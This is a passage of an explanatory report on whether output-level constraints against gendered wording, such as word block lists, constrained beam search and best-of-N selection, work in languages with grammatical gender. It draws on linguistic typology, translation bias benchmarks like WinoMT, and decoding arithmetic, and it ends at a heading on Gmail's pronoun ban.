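# Do output-level fairness constraints on gendered language work in languages with grammatical gender?

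## How languages mark a person's gender, and what an output constraint can act on

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models learn gender biases from their training text, such as writing "she" for a nurse and "he" for an engineer when nobody has mentioned either person's gender. Some developers try to change these biases in the model itself. Others use an output-level constraint, which is a rule or procedure that changes the text a model emits without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal representations. Examples include a filter that stops a model from writing "he" or "she" and a translation service that shows masculine and feminine versions side by side.

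Researchers designed most of these constraints for English, which marks a person's gender mainly in the pronouns "he" and "she". Spanish, German, Hebrew and Urdu also mark it on articles, nouns, adjectives or verbs, so speakers often cannot finish a sentence about someone without choosing a gender. Whether a constraint still works in such a language depends on which words mark gender and at what stage of producing the text the constraint applies.

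### Grammatical gender and agreement

In linguistics, gender is primarily a property of nouns. A language with grammatical gender sorts its nouns into classes, and other words agree with the noun, so articles, adjectives, pronouns or verbs take a form that matches its class. *Number of Genders* (Corbett, 2013), a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (an online database that maps grammatical features across languages), treats agreement as the test of whether a language has gender. In Russian, "the magazine lay on the table" needs the verb *ležal*, "the book lay on the table" needs *ležala*, and "the letter lay on the table" needs *ležalo*. The verb changes only because the noun does, so the three nouns must belong to different classes. A noun's ending is not a reliable guide to its class, since *djadja*, "uncle", ends in *-a* like many feminine nouns but takes masculine agreement.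 Pairs like "poet" and "poetess" don't amount to a gender system, because no other word in the sentence has to change with them.

By this test, 112 of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have gender, and 50 of those have exactly two classes. English is included only because Corbett counts the link between "the girl" and a later "she" as agreement, and gender systems based only on pronouns are rare. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition from the linguist R. M. W. Dixon, which also requires that every noun belong to a class and that the classes correlate with sex.

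That correlation is weak for things and fairly strong for people. A table is masculine in German (*der Tisch*) and feminine in French (*la table*), but readers infer nothing about tables from this. With nouns for people, the class usually follows referential gender, the gender of the person spoken about, but there are exceptions. German *das Mädchen*, "the girl", is neuter, and a later pronoun may be either *es* ("it") or *sie* ("she"). French *la personne* is feminine even when the person is a man. Hellinger and Bußmann, in *Gender across languages*, therefore distinguish grammatical gender, referential gender, lexical gender (the "female" in the meaning of "mother") and social gender (the expectation that a nurse is a woman). The distinction matters in practice because a program that measured a French text's fairness by counting feminine articles would count every *la personne* as a woman.

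### Three types of language

Psychologists who study language and gender usually sort languages into three types, and commonly cite *Representation of the Sexes in Language* (Stahlberg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) for the overview. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, German, Hebrew and Urdu, every noun has a class and much of the sentence agrees with it. In natural gender languages, such as English, most nouns for people ("neighbour", "teacher") can refer to anyone, and pronouns mark gender. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, generally have no gendered nouns, and they have no gendered pronouns. Finnish *hän*, for example, means both "he" and "she".

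Real languages are less tidy, and Gygax and colleagues use five groups instead. They set Norwegian and Dutch apart because these languages sort nouns into classes but mostly use a single word for a teacher or doctor of either sex. They also separate Basque, which has a few gendered suffixes and verb forms, from Turkish and Finnish. Even a fully genderless language can express gender through its vocabulary. Turkish has *erkek* for "man" or "male" and *kız* for "girl", and Stahlberg and colleagues found no language without some expression for maleness and femaleness. A filter for gendered grammatical forms would therefore catch almost nothing in Turkish, but a model can still treat women and men differently in what it writes about a *kız* and an *erkek*.

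The table shows two English sentences, the second without a pronoun, in five languages. Each word that marks the doctor's gender is in bold. The Hebrew is in Latin letters, and its prefix *she-* means "that".

| Language | "The doctor said she was tired" | "The doctor was tired" (woman / man) |
|---|---|---|
| English | The doctor said **she** was tired. | The doctor was tired. (same for both) |
| Spanish | **La doctora** dijo que estaba **cansada**. | **La doctora** estaba **cansada**. / **El doctor** estaba **cansado**. |
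| German | **Die Ärztin** sagte, dass **sie** müde war. | **Die Ärztin** war müde. / **Der Arzt** war müde. |
| Hebrew | Ha-**rof'a** **amra** she-**hi** **ayefa**. | Ha-**rof'a** **hayta** **ayefa**. / Ha-**rofe** **haya** **ayef**. |
| Turkish | Doktor yorgun olduğunu söyledi. | Doktor yorgundu. (same for both) |

English has one gendered word in the first sentence, the pronoun, and none in the second, so deleting or avoiding the pronoun removes gender altogether. Spanish has three gendered words in each. The natural Spanish sentence has no pronoun because the verb ending makes it unnecessary, so a rule written for "he" and "she" and translated word for word would have nothing to apply to. German marks gender on the article, the noun and the pronoun but not on *müde*, because German adjectives do not change after "to be". Hebrew does not mark gender on the article but does mark it on the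 verb "said", which is *amra* for a woman and *amar* for a man. Neither Turkish sentence marks gender, so a system that translates them into Spanish must supply a gender that the input never gave. The gender a model supplies in this case is its default gender.

### The speaker and the person addressed

The doctor in these sentences is a third person, where English speakers expect to find gender. Another World Atlas chapter, Siewierska's *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, covers 378 languages. In 254 of them, pronouns don't mark gender, and in 61, only third person singular pronouns do, as in English. Eighteen languages mark gender in the third person and also on "I", "we" or "you". Many Semitic languages have different words for "you" for a man and a woman (Hebrew *ata* and *at*), and Spanish distinguishes *nosotros* from *nosotras* for "we".

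Pronoun counts understate how often this happens, because verbs and adjectives can mark the gender of a speaker or addressee even when the pronoun does not. Szuba, Redl and de Hoop (2022), in *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, give the example of a poster about a lost cat. The English "Have you seen this cat?" works for any passer-by. Polish needs *widziałaś* for a woman and *widziałeś* for a man, so the cat's owner must print either the masculine form for everybody or both forms. In Spanish, a tired man says *estoy cansado* and a tired woman says *estoy cansada*. In Urdu, the same remark ends in *gaya hun* for a man and *gayi hun* for a woman.

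Chatbots produce these sentences routinely. A chatbot addresses the user in nearly every reply and often refers to itself, but it usually has no information about the user's gender and has no gender of its own. The problem doesn't appear in English because neither "you" nor "I" changes with gender, so people designing English-language tests of gendered output have no reason to check for it.

### The masculine generic

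When grammar requires a gendered form but the facts don't determine which one, most of these languages conventionally use the masculine generic, a masculine form for a mixed group or a person whose gender is unknown. French *les médecins sont arrivés*, "the doctors have arrived", can describe a group of men or a mixed group, but feminine forms are not used generically. Gygax and colleagues recount that seventeenth-century French grammarians deliberately gave the masculine priority because they thought men nobler, and that German grammarians began to describe masculine nouns as covering both sexes only around the start of the twentieth century.

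Most of the evidence suggests that readers do not take generic masculine forms as neutral, so a model that writes them everywhere could do worse than sound old-fashioned. In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) showed people a sentence about a group, such as social workers walking through a station, followed by a sentence that mentioned "some of the women" or "some of the men". Participants judged whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first. In English, stereotypes about the occupation influenced the answers. In French and German, where the group noun was in the masculine plural, readers favoured continuations about men whatever the stereotype, and they took longer to accept those about women.

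Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeating a German study from 2001 that had only 90 participants. Twelve laboratories in Germany, Austria and Switzerland told 1,479 people that they were taking part in a survey about media use and celebrities, and asked them to name three singers, three athletes, three politicians and three television hosts. Participants were randomly assigned to read the request with the masculine plural (*Politiker*), the paired form (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*) or the "internal I" (*PolitikerInnen*), a spelling that capitalizes the I in the feminine ending to cover both sexes. On average, the twelve names included 2.47 women after the masculine, 3.6 after the paired form and 5.52 after the internal I.

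The highest figure, for the internal I, should be discounted somewhat. This form differs from the plain feminine plural by one capital letter, and 8 per cent of the people who read it named only women, mostly because they thought the question asked for women. Excluding such people did not change the ranking of the forms.

The researchers also tested wording with no gendered noun, such as "three persons in the domain of politics". Participants named about 1.2 times as many women as after the masculine form, but fewer than after any of the inclusive forms. The difference from the masculine form was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded 127 people who had read the instruction as asking for one sex only. This suggests that the masculine form is not the whole cause of the bias. Part of the cause may lie outside language, since participants thought men were more present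 in the media in every category except singers. A text with no gendered words can therefore still leave readers thinking of men, which is a problem for any constraint that aims at neutral wording.

There is less evidence about addressing people in the masculine. In *The effect of language on performance*, Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2021) gave adults in Israel a six-question mathematics test in Hebrew and varied the grammatical gender of the instructions. Among native speakers, women scored 54.5 per cent when addressed in the masculine and 59.5 per cent when addressed in the feminine, a difference just short of the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.059). Men scored 64.0 per cent when addressed in the feminine and 70.1 per cent when addressed in the masculine. Szuba and colleagues timed Polish readers and found that they were faster on verbs that matched their own gender, which puts women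 at a disadvantage when a text uses the masculine for everyone. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, verbs of the wrong gender did not slow readers down relative to a verbal noun without gender. Szuba and colleagues also cite a few studies of third-person forms that found no male bias, so the size of the effect probably varies with the form and the task.

A Spanish or German output full of masculine generics is grammatical and conventional, but many readers will still picture men. A constraint that makes a language model use fewer feminine words and default to masculine ones therefore does not remove gender from the text.

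### How a model picks its words

A model does not produce a sentence directly. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) writes this as a distribution over the next token *y*ₜ given the prompt, the question and everything written so far:

*p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, question, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

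A separate procedure, decoding, turns these probabilities into text. The choice of decoding procedure affects gender in the output even if the model stays the same. Suppose, for example, that a model translating "The doctor was tired" into Spanish gives *El* a probability of 0.6 as the first word and *La* 0.4.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if the model gives *El* a probability of 0.6 and *La* 0.4, it writes *El* every time. Plain sampling chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so about four translations in ten come out feminine. Most chat systems sample with adjustments. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution first. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is in effect squared and rescaled, and *La* drops from 0.4 to about 0.31. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes truncation as deleting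 the least probable tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Truncation can therefore make an unlikely feminine form impossible.

Beam search looks further ahead. It keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, the beam width, extends each by every possible token, and retains the best of the results by total probability. With a width of two, both *El* and *La* survive the first step. Now let the model give *doctor* a probability of 0.5 after *El* and *médico* 0.45, and give *doctora* 0.6 after *La*. Multiplying along each path gives:

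- *El doctor*: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- *El médico*: 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27
- *La doctora*: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The two best candidates are both masculine, so beam search drops the feminine sentence after two words. A width of three would have kept it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the usual width at two to five, with diminishing returns beyond that. Beam search has mattered most in machine translation. It does poorly at open-ended writing, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, so methods built on it have limited use in today's chatbots.

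Agreement adds a dependence between gendered words that the arithmetic for English lacks. Once a Spanish sentence has begun with *La*, the forms *doctora* and *cansada* follow almost automatically, because a competent model gives mismatched endings very little probability. The first gendered word is often the first word of a Spanish sentence, whereas in "The doctor said she was tired" the English model writes three words before it marks gender.

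### Where a constraint can act

The earliest point to intervene is when the model chooses a single token. A developer can forbid a set of words by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest, so that each permitted word *w* gets *p*(*w*) / (1 − *p*(forbidden words)). Gentler methods raise or lower probabilities instead. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one called DExperts, which combines the main model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model to make wanted text more likely and unwanted text less likely. All these methods need a way to recognise the words to act on, and errors in recognition can suppress harmless text. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) cites work in which techniques for reducing toxic language also suppressed African-American English, because the detector misclassified the dialect as offensive.

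A constraint can also act on the search, by changing which partial sentences the decoder keeps. Grid beam search ensures that required words appear somewhere in the result, and *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) lists related methods that handle combinations such as "this word or that one, but not a third". In the Spanish example, a rule of this kind could reserve a place in the beam for *La doctora*. Because it works on whole sequences, it can in principle keep article, noun and adjective consistent, unlike a ban on single words, which ignores the rest of the sentence.

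A system can also act after the model has finished, by choosing among complete answers or rewriting one. In best-of-N selection, the model samples N answers, a scoring function rates each one, and the system returns the highest-rated. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) treats this mainly as a way to get more correct answers, but the score can also measure gender balance. Selection is limited by what the model already tends to write. If 40 per cent of samples are feminine, a set of five contains at least one feminine version about 92 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent are feminine, the figure falls to about 23 per cent, and when the set contains no feminine version, the scoring function cannot select one. Rewriting avoids that limit but requires a second program that can correctly change every agreeing word.

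The last decision is how many versions to show the user. A system that shows both *La doctora estaba cansada* and *El doctor estaba cansado* does not have to guess the doctor's gender, but it must detect that the input left the gender open and produce two sentences that differ only in gender.

Surveys of bias reduction group methods a little differently than this report does. *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts them by whether they apply before training, during training, during generation, or after generation. The third group, as *Fairness in Large Language Models* defines it, includes both changes to decoding and model editing, which alters a trained model's parameters without a full round of training. This report groups model editing with training rather than with output-level constraints, because it changes the model itself.

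An instruction such as "use gender-neutral language" changes the model's input and therefore the probabilities it computes, but nothing checks or corrects the text that follows. Such a prompt is easy to mistake for an output constraint because the result may look the same to a user. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* discusses asking a model to enforce a constraint on itself as another way to produce constrained text, but the model can fail to comply. A request for neutral wording in Hebrew depends on whether the model has learned what neutral Hebrew looks like, while an output constraint that bans a word holds regardless of what the model has learned. A developer who can reach a model only through a company's chat service may be unable to change its probabilities or its search, and can then control only the prompt, the finished answer, and how many answers to show.

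## What models assume when gender is not stated

How much an output constraint has to change depends on how strongly the model favors one gender by default. If a model translating "The doctor was tired" into Spanish gives *La* a probability of 0.4, a small adjustment will produce *La doctora* about half the time. If the probability is 0.01, the constraint has to override the model in nearly every sentence. Researchers have measured these defaults mainly through translation.

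English often lets a model avoid specifying a person's gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested image-describing models on pictures in which the person's gender was unclear. Most of the models answered an open question with neutral wording such as "the person is arranging flowers", but they leaned towards male when forced to choose. Spanish and Italian grammar forces the same choice in many ordinary sentences.

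### The WinoMT test set

The usual test is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). It consists of 3,888 English sentences, most of which mention two people by their roles and contain a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation uses *la doctora*. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. Stereotypical pairings, such as a female nurse, are as common as anti-stereotypical ones, such as a female doctor. The pairings are classified using US labour statistics.

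Scoring is automatic. After a system translates the sentences, an alignment program finds the word in each translation that corresponds to "doctor", and a second program works out that word's gender from its form or its article. Native speakers who checked samples in all eight target languages agreed with the automatic result 87 per cent of the time, and with each other 90 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the written form doesn't show gender. The male and female words for "baker" have the same spelling in Hebrew, and the shortened article *l'* in French and Italian goes with both genders.

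The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of sentences in which the translated role has the right gender. A second measure compares how well the system handles men and women. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For the feminine, precision is the share of feminine translations that should be feminine, and recall is the share of feminine sentences that are translated as feminine. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 masculine sentences and 40 of 100 feminine ones right, and every error produces the other gender. Its masculine F1 is 0.72 and its feminine F1 is 0.53, a masculine–feminine gap of about 19 points. A third measure, the stereotype gap, subtracts the F1 score on anti-stereotypical sentences from the score on stereotypical ones. Both gaps should ideally be zero. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation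 Problem* (2020) points out that a large negative gap is as undesirable as a large positive one, because it means the system is skewed towards feminine or anti-stereotypical translations.

The 2019 scores are out of date, but they show why measuring a single gap is not enough. Microsoft Translator's German had the highest accuracy of any system tested, 74.1 per cent, and a masculine–feminine gap of zero, meaning it handled men and women equally well overall. But its stereotype gap was 30.2 points, meaning it did much worse on people in jobs stereotypically associated with the other gender. Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1 per cent of Spanish sentences and 39.6 per cent of Italian ones.

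### Correct forms that do not depend on the pronoun

A translation can have the right gender even if the pronoun did not influence it. A system that always writes *la bibliotecaria* for "librarian" is right whenever the pronoun is "she". On a balanced set of sentences with "he" and "she", a system that always picks the stereotypical gender scores 50 per cent, and so does one that puts every role in the masculine.

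Stanovsky and colleagues found an early sign of this problem when they put "pretty" before each woman's role and "handsome" before each man's. Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent. The pronoun in each sentence already indicated the person's gender, so the adjectives should have made no difference.

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a stricter measure, minimal pair accuracy. They took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A system gets credit only if it writes *la bibliotecaria* for the first and *il bibliotecario* for the second:

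minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both genders right / all pairs

The all-stereotype system and the all-masculine system both score zero. Of three dedicated English-to-Italian translation models, OPUS-MT scored 6.1 per cent, NLLB-200 30.2 per cent and mBART 38.5 per cent. *GRUFF* (2026) measures a related failure in German, which is how far an occupation's stereotype leads models to pick a pronoun that contradicts the gender of the article and noun.

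Some accuracy measures reward a system for leaving gender out. The official score of MT-GenEval, another translation test, counts any output as correct if it contains no word of the wrong gender. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) notes that an empty output gets a perfect score. A filter that deleted every gendered word would also get one. The paper adds a requirement that the output contain a word of the right gender. On passages where only the preceding sentence reveals the person's gender, accuracy was 47.0 per cent when the model saw only the sentence being translated, 67.5 per cent with the surrounding paragraph and 72.9 per cent with explicit instructions.

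### Measuring the default directly

Minimal pairs show whether a model responds to a gendered pronoun, but not which gender it assumes without one. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured this default in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* by replacing "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and adjusting the verbs. Nothing in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair" indicates the developer's gender, so the Italian translation can be masculine or feminine. The researchers call the split between masculine and feminine translations the model's prior bias.

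The three models compared have the same architecture and 7 billion parameters each. Llama2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama2 after continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of text, here both single-language text and translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses, here for translation tasks.

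| Model | Correct with masculine pronoun | Correct with feminine pronoun | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine default with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Llama2's low minimal pair accuracy comes partly from stereotypes and partly from a general preference for the masculine. It translated 40.1 per cent of anti-stereotypical sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 13.1 per cent of pairs. For about two-thirds of the anti-stereotypical sentences it got right, it therefore got the stereotypical version wrong. It was right for 70.2 per cent of men in typically female jobs, but for only 9.9 per cent of women in typically male jobs. It often seems to have written the masculine *il bibliotecario* ("the librarian") whichever pronoun the source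 used. When the librarian is a man, that translation is correct and so counts as overcoming a stereotype.

Continued pretraining changed almost nothing. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy on feminine sentences and roughly tripled minimal pair accuracy, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on masculine sentences. It also changed which jobs the model could translate correctly in both genders. About three-quarters of the pairs that Llama2 and TowerBase got right involved typically female jobs, and neither model ever translated "mechanic" as *la meccanica*. TowerInstruct's correct pairs split almost evenly between typically female and typically male jobs. However, three-quarters of its translations were masculine when the English gave no gender, and the older mBART still had slightly higher minimal pair accuracy.

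The scoring program could not find a gender in 9 to 13 per cent of ordinary WinoMT translations. Standard accuracy counts these cases as errors, while the prior bias figure excludes them. Some are mistranslations or alignment errors, but a deliberately neutral Italian wording would also count as an error, so WinoMT accuracy is a poor way to judge constraints that aim at neutral language.

### What happens inside the model

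In the same study, Manna and colleagues examined how the models process the pronoun. A model computes each new word partly from a weighted mixture of earlier words. It calculates these weights, called attention, in many parallel units called heads, which are arranged in layers. The researchers measured the attention from the Italian profession noun and its article to the English feminine pronoun, averaging over 195 pairs that each model had translated correctly.

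The strongest effects were in two heads of layer 15. In one, attention to the pronoun was 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. In the other, it was 0.12 in Llama2 and 0.16 in both Tower models. When the models translated the person the pronoun did not refer to, attention to the pronoun in these heads was at most 0.04. The heads therefore seem to link the pronoun to the right person.

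Most of this increase in attention to the pronoun came with continued pretraining, but the masculine default stayed at about 85 per cent and minimal pair accuracy fell slightly. The output changed only after instruction tuning, which increased attention to the pronoun little further. A model can apparently register a gender cue more strongly without using it more often, which matters when judging a model's fairness by its wording alone.

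The evidence for this is limited. The attention weights show only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the heads to see whether the translations changed. They measured attention only in pairs the models got right, so the figures exclude the 87 per cent of pairs that Llama2 got wrong. The comparison covers only 7B models from 2023 and 2024 and one language pair, and it does not show which part of instruction tuning made the difference.

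### How firmly a model holds its default

Greedy decoding produces *El doctor* whether the model assigns the masculine form a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) asked whether translation models remain uncertain about gender when the source sentence is ambiguous. They argue that an unbiased model should be confident about gender when the sentence contains "she" and uncertain when it contains "they".

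They drew 128 sample translations of each sentence and measured how much the samples varied, using entropy. For gender alone, with a share *p* of feminine samples, entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy based on the noun is 0 if every sample has the same gender and 1 if they divide evenly. The study's main measure compares the meanings of whole sentences, so it also captures gender on verbs. In one Russian example, the noun for "courier" was always masculine, but the verb was sometimes feminine. Entropy based on the noun was 0, while the main measure gave 0.65.

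On that broader measure, the OPUS-MT models for Spanish and French were less certain when the English stated the gender, when they should have been more certain. Entropy in Spanish was 1.23 with the gender stated and 1.12 without it, and in French it was 1.79 and 1.43. The Ukrainian and Russian models did become less certain with ambiguous sentences, although they translated less well overall, so good translation evidently does not guarantee appropriate uncertainty.

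Given the researchers' example of a mechanic who called to say "they had completed the repair", OPUS-MT produced only masculine nouns in all four languages. Replacing "they" with "she" yielded 43 feminine translations out of 128 in Spanish and 72 in Ukrainian, but none in Russian. When every candidate translation is masculine, choosing among them cannot produce a feminine one, which is one reason to steer the search itself towards a gender.

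Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested OPUS-MT after a debiasing procedure that removes gender associations from its internal representation of job titles. For the sentence with "they", the Spanish, French and Russian models still produced only masculine nouns, while the Ukrainian model switched from always producing a masculine noun to always producing a feminine one. OPUS-MT and the second system in the study, M2M100, date from about 2020 and 2021, and chatbots built since then may behave differently.

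### Natural sentences and newer models

WinoMT's sentences follow templates and refer only to third persons in named occupations. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) used more natural English sentences, in which a linguist had marked by hand whether the context revealed each person's gender. Many of the ambiguous references were "I" or "you". When TowerInstruct's Italian translations gave ambiguous references a gender, it was masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times (86 per cent masculine). For mBART, the figures were 221 and 29 (88 per cent). TowerInstruct's share is higher than its 75 per cent on the neutral version of WinoMT, perhaps because WinoMT deliberately includes many typically female jobs.

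A translation should treat a person's gender consistently even when it is unknown. In one sentence, a man tells someone, "you're still dry, you're just being nice." TowerInstruct used the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice", although both describe the same person. Italian does not always require a choice of gender. For 488 references in the English, TowerInstruct's translation had no matching gendered word, often because Italian drops subject pronouns.

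*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) includes the newest named models in this group of studies. It examines translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers translated WinoMT into Basque, removed duplicates and kept 1,827 sentences. They then had 15 systems translate these into Spanish and most of the same systems translate them into French. Because the Basque sentences don't specify the workers' gender, the researchers compared the results with official employment figures for the Basque Country.

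Every system favoured masculine forms. The most extreme case was "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5 per cent of workers are women. Averaged across systems, its masculine form appeared more than twenty times as often as men's share of the job would predict. A small expected share makes a large ratio easy to reach, but the systems also overused the masculine for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers. "Nurse" was the only job that several systems translated mostly in the feminine. The translations partly followed the real gender distribution of jobs, with correlations in Spanish of 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.

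Those three models are from 2025, so the results do not show how strong the default is in frontier models of late 2026. Murillo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, so a slight preference for the masculine would look the same as an overwhelming one. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might change its choices.

A more recent study suggests the problem persists. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (September 2026) asked language models who typically fills various roles in particular countries. The models' answers matched the patterns in surveys of people there, but when the models wrote media content in local languages, they put men in the roles too often. A model's answers about gender therefore don't reliably predict what it will write.

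### Defaults and stereotypes are separate problems

A model can give masculine forms a higher probability for every description, but by a wider margin for some descriptions than for others. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) measured the overall tendency separately from this variation in *EuroGEST*, which covers 24 models and 30 European languages. They compared the probabilities that a model gives to the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence such as "I am emotional", which in Slovak is *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. Where a sentence had no gendered form, they added "he said" or "she said", or an equivalent with a noun.

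The masculine version's share of the two probabilities, adjusted for sentence length, is the masculine rate. To measure stereotyping, the researchers divided the average rate for masculine stereotypes by the average for feminine ones:

stereotype rate = masculine rate for masculine stereotypes / masculine rate for feminine stereotypes

A value above 1 means the model leans further towards the masculine when the sentence fits a stereotype about men. Another calculation takes the average over both kinds of sentence as an estimate of the default. If the default is 0.6 and sentences about being neat have a rate of 0.45, the model leans 0.15 towards the feminine for neatness.

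All the models showed stereotyping, most strongly in associating women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Larger models stereotyped more than smaller ones in the same family. Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce it, and some tuned models stereotyped more than their base versions.

This seems to contradict the improvement in TowerInstruct, but the Italian results follow a similar pattern. Accuracy was higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones by 24.7 points for Llama2, 28.6 for TowerBase and 26.2 for TowerInstruct. Instruction tuning weakened the masculine default and made the model more responsive to pronouns, but nearly all of the gap remained. A constraint that only balances the total number of masculine and feminine forms could leave the same gap.

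EuroGEST underrepresents sentences that mark gender on several words, especially in Slavic languages. To find gendered pairs automatically, Rowe and colleagues accepted only translations that differed by up to two letters in a single word, which excluded many of these sentences. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about whether a model keeps gender consistent across a whole sentence.

### When the noun's class affects the person described

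The default is not masculine in every model or task. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to describe a fictional person in German, without mentioning an occupation or trait. Four mostly described women and the other four mostly men. Claude 3 Haiku described a woman in 93 per cent of cases, and Mistral Nemo a man in 72 per cent. A rule that always favours the feminine would correct Mistral Nemo's imbalance but worsen Claude 3 Haiku's. These were small models from around 2024, and the study used only six prompts, each repeated about 334 times.

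The noun used in the prompt also had an effect. German can call anyone *die Person*, which is grammatically feminine, or *der Mensch*, which is masculine. In GPT-4o mini's texts, the described person's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender 80 per cent of the time. In Claude 3 Haiku's, it matched 53 per cent of the time, because the model described women almost regardless of the noun. A constraint that replaces a gendered job title with *die Person* may therefore remove the explicit gender from a prompt but still influence the gender of the person described in the answer.

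A similar effect occurs in pictures. In April 2025, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, tested the image generators DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. From five languages, they chose 200 words whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype, such as the feminine French noun *une sentinelle*, "guard". They put these words and their English and Chinese equivalents into otherwise similar prompts and generated 28,800 images. Other words in the prompts agreed with the noun, so a French prompt could also contain a feminine article, adjective and participle.

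Among images that classifiers could label as male or female, 73 per cent of those generated from masculine nouns showed men, compared with 22 per cent for the English equivalents. Some of this difference may not come from grammar. The German *der Tratsch*, for instance, means gossip in the sense of talk, while the English "gossip" can also mean a person who gossips, so the two prompts are not quite equivalent.

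Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect, raising the share of women by an average of three percentage points compared with English. The difference was statistically significant in only 7 of 15 combinations of language and image generator, and in some cases the share of women fell. With DALL-E 3, for example, feminine German nouns lowered it from 53 to 25 per cent.

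## Blocking gendered words

The simplest output-level constraint is a block list. At each decoding step, a program sets the probabilities of the listed words to zero and rescales the rest. If *p*(*B*) is the total probability of the words on the list, each permitted word *w* gets the probability *p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*) / (1 − *p*(*B*)).

Suppose a model has written "Do you want to meet" and gives "him" a probability of 0.45, "her" 0.15, "them" 0.20, "up" 0.10 and all other words 0.10. Blocking "him" and "her" leaves a total of 0.40, so the program divides each remaining probability by 0.40. "Them" rises to 0.50 and "up" to 0.25, and the permitted words keep their proportions. The block doesn't change the model itself, so if the developer removed it, "him" would again be three times as likely as "her".

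*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes a filter of this kind that stopped GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from writing profanity and slurs. The method needs no training and works on any model whose probabilities the developer can access.

The main technical weakness of blocking is that it cannot look ahead, which matters more in languages with agreement. In the earlier example, a model translating "The doctor was tired" gives *El* a probability of 0.6 and *La* 0.4, and after *El* it gives *doctor* 0.5 and *médico* 0.45. A developer who wants more feminine translations blocks the masculine noun *doctor*. If the system wrote complete translations and discarded those containing the blocked word, the masculine share would fall from 60 to 43 per cent. Blocking the word during decoding leaves the share at 60 per cent, because the program has already chosen *El* when the ban takes effect. Most of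 the lost probability goes to *El médico*, which rises from 0.27 to 0.54.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general rule. For two permitted sentences *s* and *s*′,

*p*′(*s*) / *p*′(*s*′) = [*p*(*s*) / *p*(*s*′)] × [*Z*(*s*′) / *Z*(*s*)]

where *Z* multiplies together the share of probability that was still permitted at each step. *Z* is 0.5 for *El médico* and 1 for *La doctora*, so the ban doubles the masculine sentence's advantage. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) identifies the same cause: the procedure commits to an opening even when the likeliest ways of continuing it are forbidden. An English pronoun ban mostly avoids this problem, since nothing earlier in "Do you want to meet him?" depends on the pronoun's gender.

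### Gmail's ban on "him" and "her"

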